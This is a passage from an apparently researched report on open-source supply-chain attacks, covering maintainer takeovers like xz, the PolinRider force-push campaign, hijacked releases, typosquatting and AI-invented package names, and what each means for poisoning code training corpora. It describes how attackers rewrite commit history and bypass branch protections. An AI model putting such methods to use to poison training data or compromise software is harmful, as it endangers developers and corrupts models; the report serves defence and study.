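Two weeks after the discovery, the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warned that xz might not be an isolated case. Jia Tan's real identity was still a mystery at the time (Fortune, 2024). *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) described a series of similar emails to OpenJS under different names. The senders urged OpenJS to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities in a popular project and wanted to become maintainers, although they had hardly contributed before. OpenJS refused. It also recognised a similar pattern at two popular projects that it did not host, and alerted their leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

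The warning shows that people attempt such takeovers, but it is little evidence of how often they succeed. These senders asked for control almost immediately, whereas Jia Tan worked for more than a year before getting it. Patient attackers are harder to recognise, so foundations probably catch mostly the clumsy attempts.

Since then, confirmed handovers to attackers have been rare. In *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, Valsorda (2025) sorted 18 incidents by how the attacker first got in, leaving out packages that were malicious from the start. Two began with a handover. One was xz, and the other was polyfill.io, a service supplying code to websites. The attacker bought polyfill.io's web address and GitHub organisation. The cause of a third case is unclear. Five began with phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their login details.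 In April 2026 Valsorda reclassified a 2025 incident he had blamed on a handover, after learning that the attacker had exploited a project's automation.

In the closest case from 2025, an attacker broke into the account of a former maintainer of the JavaScript package "is", then claimed in July that npm had removed the account by mistake. The main maintainer restored its access, according to OpenSourceMalware's *The Social Engineering Playbook Attackers Use to Target OSS Maintainers*. In the best-known attack of early 2026, on the package axios, the attackers took over the maintainer's computer, so no one had to grant them rights.

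Theft may have replaced infiltration because it is so much faster. But takeovers would also take a long time to show up. Jia Tan needed almost 28 months from the first patch to the first malicious release, so an imitator who started in April 2024 and worked at the same pace would have been ready in about August 2026. Incidents from 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence about whether such imitators exist. Infiltration has probably also become easier, because AI agents could build up a record of useful contributions for many false identities at once.

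### Projects that depend on one person

An attacker looking for another overworked maintainer has many to choose from. About half of popular npm packages have a single maintainer, and the share falls only among the most downloaded packages. Open Source Security found ten packages with over a billion monthly downloads, and one of them had a single maintainer. One person often maintains several projects. About 900,000 people maintain the more than 4 million single-person projects on npm, so an attacker who wins one maintainer's trust may get access to more than one package.

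Nesbitt (2026), in *Weekend at Bernies*, checked whether the 5,874 repositories behind the most widely used packages on sixteen registries were still maintained. He counted 48.8% as active. Another 20.2% were dormant, meaning they had little development but someone with access had responded to a request in the past year. In 12.1%, the owner had formally closed the repository or nobody with access had responded to requests. The remaining 18.9% had received no requests. In 156 of the dormant repositories, only one person with access had done anything all year.

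Many of these projects are small, finished tools that need little work, so a quiet repository is not necessarily in trouble. It is still a plausible target, because its owner may welcome an offer to take it over, as Tarr did. Nesbitt found 1,414 packages that came from unresponsive or dormant repositories and had only one account able to publish new versions.

The number of maintainers is an unreliable sign of a project's safety. A corpus builder who preferred projects with at least two would have rated xz safer after Collin was joined by Jia Tan, who later put a backdoor in it.

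### What might prevent a takeover

Ginn and Arasaratnam advise projects to have a second developer review every change before merging, even a maintainer's own, but they add "if possible", and a lone maintainer may have nobody to ask. The xz case suggests that a second approver would not have been enough. Collin seems to have missed the typing error in the build settings, he could not have read the disguised test files, and the activating script reached users without passing through a merge. A project would also need a second person to approve release files, or a way for outsiders to rebuild them from the repository and compare. Two-person approval looks more useful against someone who wants to poison training data, since the poisoned examples have to be readable and a colleague would have to approve them. Neither Valsorda nor Ginn and Arasaratnam give an example of a second approver stopping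 a disloyal maintainer.

Paying maintainers would address the exhaustion that attackers exploited at xz and event-stream. Tarr suggested it in 2018, though he preferred that companies and developers help maintain the packages they use. The main objection is that money gives maintainers time but does not make them loyal, and a fund for xz in 2023 could well have paid Jia Tan. Some evidence suggests that a small fund could reach the packages that matter most. Nesbitt's *Showing Our Work* (2026) reports on a model by Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner of how better or worse maintenance would spread through 718,750 Python packages. The 97 packages supported by one fund accounted for 38% of the harm the model predicted if maintenance collapsed everywhere. Nesbitt helps run that fund but had no part in the study. The model estimates where support would matter, but it does not show whether paid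 maintainers are any better at resisting a takeover.

Succession rules would give a tired maintainer an alternative to relying on a helpful stranger. Valsorda's company Geomys, which pays professional maintainers with money from corporate clients, has begun acting as a "maintainer of last resort" for security projects in the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *Maintainers of Last Resort*, thinks the arrangement is working well and cites its work on bluemonday, a library that cleans up web content. But it covers only a handful of projects in one language, and most registries have no comparable service. Their rules for abandoned packages are generally written for cases where somebody wants to take over the name, and making that easy for honest volunteers also makes it easy for attackers.

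Succession also involves removing people who have left, since the attacker got into the "is" package through an old account that still had access. Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend that projects regularly review who their maintainers are. But volunteers can value access even when they no longer use it. *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026), on a dispute over control of the Ruby language's package tools, notes that people who lose ownership of a package also lose its download figures from their public profile. In that community, merge rights had also been a step towards paid work. The report suggests that registries keep crediting former maintainers, which would make it easier to withdraw rights without seeming to punish anyone.

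The strictest proposal is to check who people are. According to Increment, Debian developers must study the project's manual, find a mentor and meet a member who can vouch for their identity before they get commit access. Such checks would make sock puppets much harder to use, but they shut out volunteers who cannot travel or have good reasons to stay anonymous. They can also lead to judging people by their nationality. In 2025, Open Source Security objected to a news story that presented a widely used tool as a risk because its only maintainer was Russian, and argued that a Russian attacker would pretend to come from elsewhere. Debian's checks applied only to its own developers, and it still distributed the xz backdoor because the code came from a project without such checks.

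Identity checks also assume that the person who passes them keeps control of the account and stays honest. The malicious xz commits came at unusual hours for Jia Tan, and Securelist says somebody else may have used the account to make them, or attackers may have recruited a genuine contributor only in early 2024. If either is true, a check in 2022 would have found nothing wrong.

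## Stolen accounts and rewritten history

An attacker who steals a maintainer's account immediately gets the merge rights that Jia Tan worked for more than a year to earn. GitHub checks an account's permissions before accepting an upload, but it can't be sure that the owner is using the account. Attackers often steal a token, a string of characters that lets a program act for an account without a password. If the account has merge rights and the project doesn't require a second person's approval, the attacker can put code straight into the main branch. The code then looks as if the maintainer approved it, although the maintainer may never have seen it.

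In November 2026, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* described a campaign that used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories. Maintainers could refuse those pull requests. In another campaign, known as PolinRider, attackers mostly used stolen accounts to alter the account owners' own repositories, where no one else had to approve the changes.

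### The PolinRider campaign

Researchers link PolinRider to North Korean state hackers, who use it to steal developers' passwords and cryptocurrency. It may have started as early as February 2025, according to *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026). Many victims were looking for work, and malware infected their computers through a coding test from a fake recruiter or something a fake hiring site got them to install. The malware then used their GitHub access to add malicious code to their repositories, which could infect other developers who downloaded and ran the projects.

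Two organisations have published running totals:

| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Repositories | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | OpenSourceMalware | 675 | 352 |
| 11 April | OpenSourceMalware | 1,951 | 1,047 |
| 9 July | OpenSourceMalware | 4,367 | 2,152 |
| November | Apiiro | 7,609 | 2,330 |

The first three rows come from OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March* (2026). The last row comes from the security company Apiiro, whose figures appear in ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026). Apiiro also found that the attackers hit 2,040 repositories in the eleven days from 27 October to 6 November, more than a quarter of the total it counted.

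Between July and November, the number of repositories went up by 74% and the number of accounts by only 8%. The attackers may have altered more repositories per victim, but the two organisations may also have searched differently, so the rise isn't a reliable measure of growth.

On 24 November, the security company SafeDep reported finding a newer variant of the malicious code in 375 repositories belonging to 260 accounts. Apiiro's larger figure covers the whole campaign, not just this variant. SafeDep saw no evidence that the variant had spread through npm or PyPI, although the campaign has also used hijacked npm accounts.

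All these totals are probably too low. For OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider DPRK Attack Expands Across GitHub* (2026), researchers searched GitHub for traces of the malware. They checked 36 of the new finds at random, and all were real victims. If the sample was representative, the share of false alarms was very likely below 8%. But the search could not find repositories that owners had deleted or made private, or malicious code outside the default branch.

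Code on a side branch stays out of a training corpus that takes only main branches, as The Stack v2 does. A deleted repository can still end up in a corpus if an archive copied it before the deletion.

Of the 2,417 repositories that OpenSourceMalware found in its July search, 2,260 belonged to personal accounts. Few of these probably had a reviewer besides the owner. The attackers also gained the owner's record, so a corpus builder who distrusts new accounts would still accept code from a developer with five years of ordinary work. The campaign reached some better-known projects too. *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos* (Faisal, 2026) lists Neutralinojs, a toolkit for building desktop programs, among the victims.

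In some cases the attackers didn't need the victim's account. OpenSourceMalware found 34 copies of one fake coding test that developers had completed and uploaded to GitHub themselves, without knowing that it relied on a malicious package. The attackers have also sent malicious pull requests to large projects, including Microsoft's code editor VS Code, where changes had to get past reviewers.

### What a rewritten commit hides

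An ordinary upload adds a new commit to a project's history, where other developers can see it. PolinRider's malware instead replaced commits the victim had already made. According to ThreatRoundup, the replacements kept the original author, message and date, and a force-push overwrote the originals. Someone reading the project's history would see what looked like a familiar change by a known contributor, dated months or years before the attack.

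Git, the system that records these histories, takes a commit's author and date from whoever creates the commit, so an attacker can falsify both. GitHub separately records when an upload arrived and which account sent it. Git also gives each commit an identifier calculated from its contents and the commits before it, so a replacement has a different identifier. Anyone who kept an older copy can detect the swap, but someone downloading the project for the first time has nothing to compare it with.

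A corpus builder who accepts only code committed before 2025, to avoid recent attacks, would still accept a commit that an attacker rewrote in November 2026 if it kept its original 2023 date. A builder who favours experienced developers could make a similar mistake, because the history credits the victim with the attacker's code. A genuine review record can also mislead, because the project's pull request page may show that a maintainer approved a change in 2023 while the main branch now contains a different version of it.

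An archive can help if it copied the repository both before and after the attack, since it then holds both versions. If it first copied the repository after the force-push, it has only the forged history.

The developers of Plone, a system for managing websites, had to repair rewritten history in January 2026. Van Rees (2026), in *Security incident on plone GitHub org with force pushes*, explains that attackers had planted a token in a former contributor's account and waited two months before using it. On 7 January they force-pushed malicious code to five repositories. GitHub automatically noted the force-pushes on some open pull requests, which alerted the developers.

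The developers still missed one altered commit at first. It was on a project's main branch and looked like a routine version update from 18 December. The date in the commit did not match GitHub's date for the last upload. Van Rees had removed the code by 31 January, so it was there for up to 24 days.

Starting in March 2026, a campaign called ForceMemo, first reported by the company StepSecurity, also used stolen credentials to rewrite repository history in the same way. HEAL Security lists machine-learning research code among ForceMemo's targets. OpenSourceMalware's *TasksJacker DPRK Attack Compromises GitHub Users Via VS Code Tasks* attributes ForceMemo to a separate group, so stopping PolinRider would not stop others from using the method.

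### A clean package and an altered repository

In the attacks on xz and event-stream, the repository lacked an essential part of the malicious code that users received. In the attack on antd-img-crop, the repository contained malicious code that the npm package did not. Web developers use this small library to let people crop pictures, and download it from npm about 98,000 times a week. On 31 October 2026, an attacker used the maintainer's GitHub account to replace a commit in the library's repository. Antipov (2026) reports in *В npm чисто, в GitHub — загрузчик шпиона* that the forged commit copied a release from 12 March, including its author, date and message, but added code that would install a password-stealing program when somebody built the project.

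The npm package remained clean, as Fadda (2026) also reports in *Il force-push che ruba criptovalute*. People who installed the library the usual way were safe, and a security company that scanned only npm would have found nothing wrong. But anyone who copied the repository that day for a training corpus would have collected the malicious version, dated more than seven months too early.

SafeDep published its findings on 3 November, three days after the force-push. The rewrite left two visible clues that a corpus storing only files does not preserve. The original commits had the "Verified" badge that GitHub gives to digitally signed commits, but the replacements did not. GitHub's activity log also still listed the force-push.

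Somebody had already used the same maintainer's account on 21 August to add similar malicious code to hugo-paper, a design template for websites, where it stayed until 21 October. Ten days after its removal, the attacker attacked antd-img-crop, and SafeDep believed in November that the account was still compromised. Removing malicious code from a repository does little good if the attacker can still use the account. The methods resembled those of the North Korean fake-recruiter campaigns, but Antipov cautions that this does not prove who was responsible.

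The attackers who targeted axios, a widely used JavaScript package, altered only its releases. On 31 March 2026 they used the maintainer's stolen npm access to publish two malicious versions. Antiy's *Axios Targeted by "Command Blitz"* notes that neither had a matching commit on GitHub. npm removed both at 03:15 UTC, a little over two hours after the second appeared. A corpus builder who used only the GitHub repository would not have collected the malicious code.

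A builder could set aside any project whose repository differs from its latest release. This would have flagged antd-img-crop, but it would also flag many honest projects, because maintainers often convert or compress code before publishing it, and the repository usually contains unreleased work.

The comparison also fails when both copies come from the same altered source. OpenSourceMalware describes PolinRider victims on Packagist, the main registry for PHP packages. The attackers had force-pushed malicious code into the GitHub repositories behind the packages, so the registry copies matched the repositories.

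### PHP, Shai-Hulud, LiteLLM and OVHcloud

An attack's effect on training data depends on which copy of the code it changes and how long the change lasts. The attack on PHP itself changed the source code, but only briefly. On 28 March 2021, somebody added two malicious commits to PHP's official repository under the names of two well-known developers, Rasmus Lerdorf and Nikita Popov. Other developers noticed the commits within hours while reading new changes, and removed them before they reached a release.

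PHP's developers first suspected that someone had broken into their server, and SLSA describes the incident that way. Popov later wrote that the server had probably been safe and that a database of user accounts might have leaked. The project then moved its official code to GitHub and required two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, from everyone who could change the code.

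The Shai-Hulud worms, programs that spread by copying themselves, mainly changed release files. In September 2025 the first worm searched infected developers' computers for passwords and tokens, then used the npm tokens it found to publish infected versions of the victims' packages. It infected more than 500 packages, and a second wave that November infected hundreds more. Registries generally removed the infected versions within hours or days.

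The worms also published stolen passwords in new public GitHub repositories and added automation files to some existing ones, but they did not generally rewrite a project's program code. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a later worm that also spread to two other registries and whose npm release carried valid provenance.

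The team behind LiteLLM, a Python package that connects software to many different AI models, lost control of its releases on 21 October 2026. The trouble began on 27 May, when a developer accidentally published a secret key in a public repository. The team noticed and overwrote the commit with a force-push, but forgot to cancel the key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that an attacker used the key on 10 October to obtain a token with the organisation owner's rights. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers by running programs in LiteLLM's repositories. Zanki later found traces of these programs (*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, 2026).

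On 21 October the attacker made LiteLLM's release system take its code from a repository with a nearly identical name, so the malicious release did not require a change to the package's own source code. A researcher at another company reported the release after 26 minutes, and it was available on PyPI for about an hour and 43 minutes in total.

The attack on OVHcloud, a French cloud company, also involved release files. Kovacs (2026), in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, reports that a hacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace the ready-to-run files of the company's command-line tool with a program that steals secrets. Researchers found that attackers had compromised the account in March, seven months before the news broke. The researchers linked the break-in to GlassWorm, the malware that also stole the credentials used in ForceMemo. Code corpora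 generally leave out ready-to-run files, so this swap probably posed little risk to training data.

The longer malicious code stays in a repository or package, the more likely an archive is to copy it. Suppose an archive visits each source once a year, at a random time, and copies whatever it finds. It would have about a one in six chance of copying hugo-paper during the 61 days when it contained malicious code, and about a one in 5,100 chance of copying LiteLLM's malicious release. Attacks on popular packages get more publicity, but a little-known repository that stays infected for two months is far more likely to end up in a snapshot.

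### Protections that were switched off or overridden

GitHub lets projects block force-pushes to chosen branches, which would prevent many of these rewrites. Plone had already done this for the main branches of most of its repositories, but the attacker succeeded on an unprotected one. Afterwards, Plone blocked force-pushes to the main and maintenance branches of all its repositories at once. Van Rees notes that not every organisation on GitHub can set such a rule centrally, so others may have to do it repository by repository.

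LiteLLM had protected its branches, but the attacker had an owner's token and overrode the protection. At antd-img-crop, either nobody had blocked force-pushes or the maintainer's account could bypass the block. A project with a single maintainer can't easily avoid this problem, because the maintainer can switch off the protection, and so can anyone who steals the maintainer's account.

Requiring two people to approve a change or release makes an attack harder, but an attacker who steals credentials from both can still get through, as happened at LiteLLM. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish updates faster, and let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had tokens from two engineers, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. The office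 device would have been harder to imitate because the attacker could not copy it over the internet.

Two-factor authentication has a similar limit, because it only protects the moment of login. GitHub has required it since 2023 for most people who contribute code. At Plone, the attackers took over the former contributor's logged-in session and used it to create a token, so they needed neither the password nor the second factor. Van Rees advises developers to check regularly for tokens they don't recognise.

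GitHub also tries to stop developers from accidentally publishing passwords and keys. Its push protection, now on by default for public repositories, blocks uploads that contain credentials in a format it recognises. It still misses many credentials. Arghire (2026), in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub*, reports that researchers found more than 500,000 working credentials in public repositories, about 200,000 of which developers had exposed after GitHub turned on the protection. Not all of them give access to source code, but each one works until somebody cancels it, so removing it from the repository, as LiteLLM did, isn't enough.

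Plone's attacker got in through a former contributor, as did the attacker who broke into the "is" package. Plone had been planning to withdraw former contributors' rights "without stepping on too many toes", as van Rees put it.

Corpus builders can't switch on these protections for other people's projects, but they could check the host's upload records and treat a repository as suspect if someone force-pushed to its main branch long after the date of its latest commit. Some legitimate projects would fail this test, since developers also force-push to tidy up their history or remove a leaked password. If an archive had saved a copy of such a project from before the force-push, a builder could compare it with the current version.

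## Package registries, where newcomers publish without approval

Anyone with an email address can publish a new package on npm or PyPI, without having to win a maintainer's trust, as Jia Tan did, or steal developers' accounts, as the PolinRider attackers did. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. The newcomer picks an unused name, uploads the files and becomes the package's maintainer. Developers can then install the package with the same command they use for a ten-year-old one.

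Registries mostly deal with malicious packages after publication. *SpellBound* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) described the process as "manual and reactive": a user reports a suspicious package, and the registry's staff investigate and remove it if they agree. Registries also place some limits on new packages. PyPI prohibits certain names, and npm puts a placeholder under some names that malware has used. In March 2024, PyPI temporarily stopped accepting new packages after a mass upload of typosquatting malware, according to *CHASE* (2026).

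Registries record when each package appeared, and public lists include many of the packages that registries have removed. Researchers can use these records to measure how long poisoned code survives when nobody has to approve it before publication.

### Names that developers confuse

Typosquatting research began in 2016, when Nikolai Tschacher tested real developers by publishing packages under misspelt names on PyPI and other registries for a master's thesis at the University of Hamburg. The packages were downloaded around 45,000 times over several months, according to *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021). An attacker evidently doesn't have to advertise a package if its name is close enough to a popular one.

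*Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) later measured how many such names exist, counting about 326,000 pairs of npm packages whose names differed by a single character. Most very short names belonged to such a pair because npm is so large, so the count is weak evidence of attacks. The researchers then looked only at names of at least ten characters, where they found a package imitating agario-client. The imitation's creators had altered its description to match the original's. npm let anyone register a name close to a popular one.

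Taylor and colleagues tried to separate likely mistakes from coincidences by searching all package names on npm and PyPI as of 19 February 2020 for ones that a developer could confuse with a popular package. Their test covered doubled, missing and swapped letters, reordered words, common typing errors, and added version numbers. It matched 12,073 names on npm (about 1% of packages there) and 1,241 on PyPI (about 0.6%). Including packages that depended on one of these, directly or indirectly, raised the share to about 3% on each registry.

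Packages with confusable names can be harmless. For example, the npm packages object-assign and object.assign each had more than ten million downloads a week. The test also missed about 40% of the packages that npm's security team had reported as typosquatting, partly because the researchers left out misspellings they thought nobody would make by accident.

One of the matches, loadsh, was a copy of an old version of lodash, a popular JavaScript library, and 63 other packages depended on it. Taylor and colleagues emailed the maintainers of these packages. Only three replied, and all three had meant to use lodash but overlooked the two swapped letters. Many of the affected packages had contained the mistake for more than a year. The copy held no malware, but it lacked later security fixes.

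Some attacks don't depend on a typing error:

- In combosquatting, the attacker uses the same words as a real package's name in a different order.
- In dependency confusion, the attacker gives a public package the same name as one that a company uses internally, and the company's software may fetch the public one by mistake.
- Other packages have new but plausible names, such as an add-on for a well-known tool. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* links more than 800 packages found in 2025 to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking operation. Nearly 43% of them mentioned a common developer tool or framework.

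A spelling check would miss most of these, because the names contain no misspelling.

### How long malicious packages last

Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) published the first large collection of real malicious packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*. They identified 469 by searching security advisories and blogs, excluding another 59 that researchers had published as demonstrations. They could obtain the code of 174 packages, which dated from November 2015 to November 2019. Of these, 61% used typosquatting and 56% started their attack during installation.

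These packages were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. The median was 67 days, so a few very long cases pulled up the average. The longest case, in which someone took over an abandoned package, lasted 1,216 days.

The sample probably overstates how long a typical known attack lasted. Registries had already deleted most of the packages, so the researchers retrieved them from mirrors (copies of a registry that other organisations run), internet archives and research collections. A package that stayed online for a year was more likely to be in one of these than a package that lasted a day. But the sample also leaves out packages nobody had yet detected, and some of those may have lasted even longer.

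Ohm and colleagues found copies of 37% of the malicious packages they knew about, mostly after the registries had removed them. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on the main mirrors of PyPI. A corpus builder who collects packages from a mirror can therefore pick up code that the registry no longer offers.

Some recent cases have lasted even longer than the average in the 2020 collection. *CHASE* mentions a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign whose operators had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. These cases made the news because they lasted so long, so they don't show what is typical today.

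Hijacked packages disappear much faster. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than two and a half days. This is most likely because established packages have many users, some of whom notice when a new version misbehaves. A new package with an unfamiliar name may have no regular users.

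Waiting before using new code helps much more against hijackings than against malicious newcomers. Santos-Grueiro calculated that developers who refused any release less than a day old would have avoided 36 of the 41 hijacked releases, and those who waited seven days would have avoided 40. A corpus builder could take a snapshot, wait a week and delete whatever registries had removed in the meantime. But half of the packages in the 2020 collection went unreported for 67 days or more.

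### Downloads and real installs

A download does not mean a person installed the package, because mirrors and security scanners routinely copy everything on a registry. Taylor and colleagues cite an estimate by npm's creators that a package can receive up to 50 downloads a day without any developer installing it.

At the estimated 50 downloads a day, a single package could reach 40,000 downloads in 800 days, which is about the total for all eight packages in Arghire's report. The package that stole cloud credentials had 37,100 downloads in more than three and a half years, or about 28 a day. Real victims probably made some of these downloads, but automated copying could account for most or even all of them.

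Hijacked packages reach far more people than packages attackers create themselves. Researchers at Databricks, a data and AI company, studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Legitimate packages that attackers had compromised made up 7% of these but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*.

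The hijacked 7% clearly matter most for protecting users, but a corpus builder's priorities may differ. If the builder collects one copy of each package, download counts don't affect how much code each package contributes. The obscure 93% would then supply most of the malicious packages in the corpus, unless the builder selects by popularity.

### Totals that measure different things

Published counts of malicious packages vary widely. Sonatype, a company that sells protection against them, identified more than 454,600 new ones in 2025. Another security company, ReversingLabs, found just over 10,000 that year, up 73%, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports 7,197 malware advisories for npm in 2025, up from 4,268 in 2024 and 1,703 in 2023.

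| Who counted | Period | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | 2025 | More than 454,600 | Malicious and unwanted packages on npm, PyPI and three other platforms |
| ReversingLabs, reported by Security Boulevard | 2025 | Just over 10,000 | Malicious open-source packages, 90% of them on npm |
| GitHub | 2025 | 7,197 | Published warnings about malware on npm |
| Databricks, reported by EconoTimes | December 2025 to October 2026 | About 5,400 | Malicious npm packages in one study |
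| Santos-Grueiro | April 2023 to September 2026 | 1,654 | Existing npm packages to which attackers added malicious versions |

Sonatype's total is so high mainly because it counts many packages besides those that steal data. The company labelled 55.9% of the packages as repository abuse, such as packages made to collect cryptocurrency rewards or get people to click on spam links. Another 27.5% were potentially unwanted, including empty packages and demonstrations with passwords left in the code. Only 5.7% stole information about the user's computer, and 3.9% stole passwords or other secrets.

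If these categories do not overlap, removing the first two leaves about 75,000 packages, still ten times GitHub's figure. The number of registries can't explain the rest of the gap, because more than 99% of the malware Sonatype found was on npm.

A single campaign can dominate a year's count of malicious packages. One automated operation, IndonesianFoods, produced 169,538 npm packages. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* lists 394,877 new packages for the last three months of the year and attributes the surge largely to one campaign. In the first quarter of 2026 the number fell to 21,764 (Sonatype, 2026), although the number of attackers might hardly have changed.

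Sonatype's running total is also hard to interpret. It rose from about 1.23 million at the end of 2025 to 1.35 million at the end of March, an increase more than five times the number of new packages reported for that quarter. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* put the total at 1.8 million by the end of June.

Smaller totals also count packages, and one attacker can publish many. In the 2020 collection, 157 of the 174 packages belonged to 21 groups whose members shared code or depended on one another. The largest group had 36 packages, which appeared in two bursts, each lasting half an hour or less. The 1,654 hijacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's census came from 33 incidents, because worms such as Shai-Hulud spread from one package to the next.

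Adding the lists together would count many packages twice. Companies and volunteers contribute to a shared public list kept by the Open Source Security Foundation, and GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* found that more than half of the new npm reports on that list each month originally came from GitHub. The list also has a folder for reports that turned out to be wrong.

### What screening finds on PyPI

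Scanning every package uploaded during a fixed period gives a better idea of how common malicious packages are. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scan of all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. An automatic detector flagged 144 of them, and human reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the false alarms were test uploads, and six were pranks.

Two other teams got similar results. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day among 91,949 packages over 37 days. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports 219 in three months, all of which PyPI confirmed and removed. All three scans found between two and three malicious packages a day, or roughly 900 to 1,100 a year. The true number is higher because no detector catches everything, but these counts don't include the spam that inflates the npm totals.

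The scans also indicate how much work it would take to check packages before publication. In the 37-day study, PyPI received about 2,500 packages a day, and the researchers set their detector to wrongly flag about 0.1% of harmless ones. This produced two false alarms a day, which a small team could easily review. At a 1% rate, there would be about 25 false alarms a day, or ten for every malicious package found, and honest newcomers would have to wait more often. The 0.1% setting requires less review but misses more malware. PyPI already has a malware reporting project and a way to quarantine suspicious packages, but *CHASE* describes automation as a continuing challenge.

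### Package names that AI models invent

AI models that write code have given attackers another source of names to register. A model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name, a developer who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's package. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

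Churilov summarises the first large study, by Spracklen and colleagues, who had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names. Of these, 81% were unique to the model that invented them, which limits how many developers an attacker could reach by registering a single name.

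In April 2026 Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The lowest rate was about the same as the lowest in 2024. Open models had done worse than the others in 2024, but the only one in this test, DeepSeek V3.2, did not. Of the 2,282 names the models invented, 104 came from all five. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models.

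At least four of the 104 names are unavailable to attackers because they belong to a section of npm that an organisation controls. PyPI's security team said its rules left 41 names on an earlier, longer version of the list open to registration, but did not say which.

The rates are also easy to overestimate. Churilov's earlier versions gave figures about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted some correct code as errors. In Python, a package's install name can differ from the name programs use to load it. For example, people install opencv-python, but programs load it as "cv2". Churilov corrected this in November 2026 by checking every name against the live registries.

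*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that run on a developer's own computer. The models invented package names in 0 to 10% of cases on routine coding tasks, and in 40 to 73% on questions designed to trigger the error. Attackers cannot normally choose a developer's questions, so the lower range is a better guide to everyday use.

Churilov also accidentally tested whether people register the invented names. The list of names that all five models invented was public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. During that time, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were too small for the comparison to detect anything less than a rise to about 10%.

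Of the 25 registered packages, one contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and registry staff sometimes reserve names to keep attackers away, so registration alone is not evidence of an attack. Whoever published the malicious package may not have got its name from a model. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. If a registry lets somebody reuse such a name, the models will still suggest it to developers.

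The evidence so far shows an opening that attackers have rarely used. Coding agents could make it more attractive because they can install packages without asking a developer, who might have noticed an odd name. But an agent can look up a package before installing it, and Churilov did not test agents that do so.

Different models may make the same mistakes partly because they learn from the same public text. Churilov suggests that tutorials and documentation often call a package by an informal name, and that several companies train their models on the same pages. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, a maintainer who corrects a wrong name in a project's instructions slightly improves future training data.

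### From registries to repositories

The registry evidence gives a rough idea of how likely an archive is to copy unreviewed poisoned code. An archive that visits once a year has about an 18% chance of copying a package that is online for 67 days, and about a one in 2,800 chance of copying a hijacked release that lasts 3.1 hours. If poisoned repositories last as long as the malicious new packages in the 2020 collection, many would end up in a snapshot.

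Malicious code may well last longer in GitHub repositories than in package registries. Security companies scan new packages constantly because their customers install them, and malware that runs during installation can be detected by its behavior. A repository can sit on GitHub for years without anyone running its code. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single search of 120,000 GitHub repositories that found 564 malicious ones nobody had reported. Detection times on registries are therefore better treated as optimistic estimates for repositories.

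The totals are much harder to apply to training data. The Stack v2 took its code from GitHub's main branches, but a package does not need a GitHub repository. Even among the regularly updated npm packages that Santos-Grueiro sampled, 14% named no source repository. An attacker who wants only to infect people who mistype a package name has little reason to create a repository. Many malicious packages that do have repositories are near-copies of one another, and a corpus builder who removes duplicates would discard most of them.

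Registry lists also mainly cover packages that steal, spam or download something harmful, because users and scanners can observe this behaviour. A package written only to influence a model need not do any of these things, so it would probably be missing from the counts and lifetimes.

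## How training corpora select code, and where maintainers' approval counts

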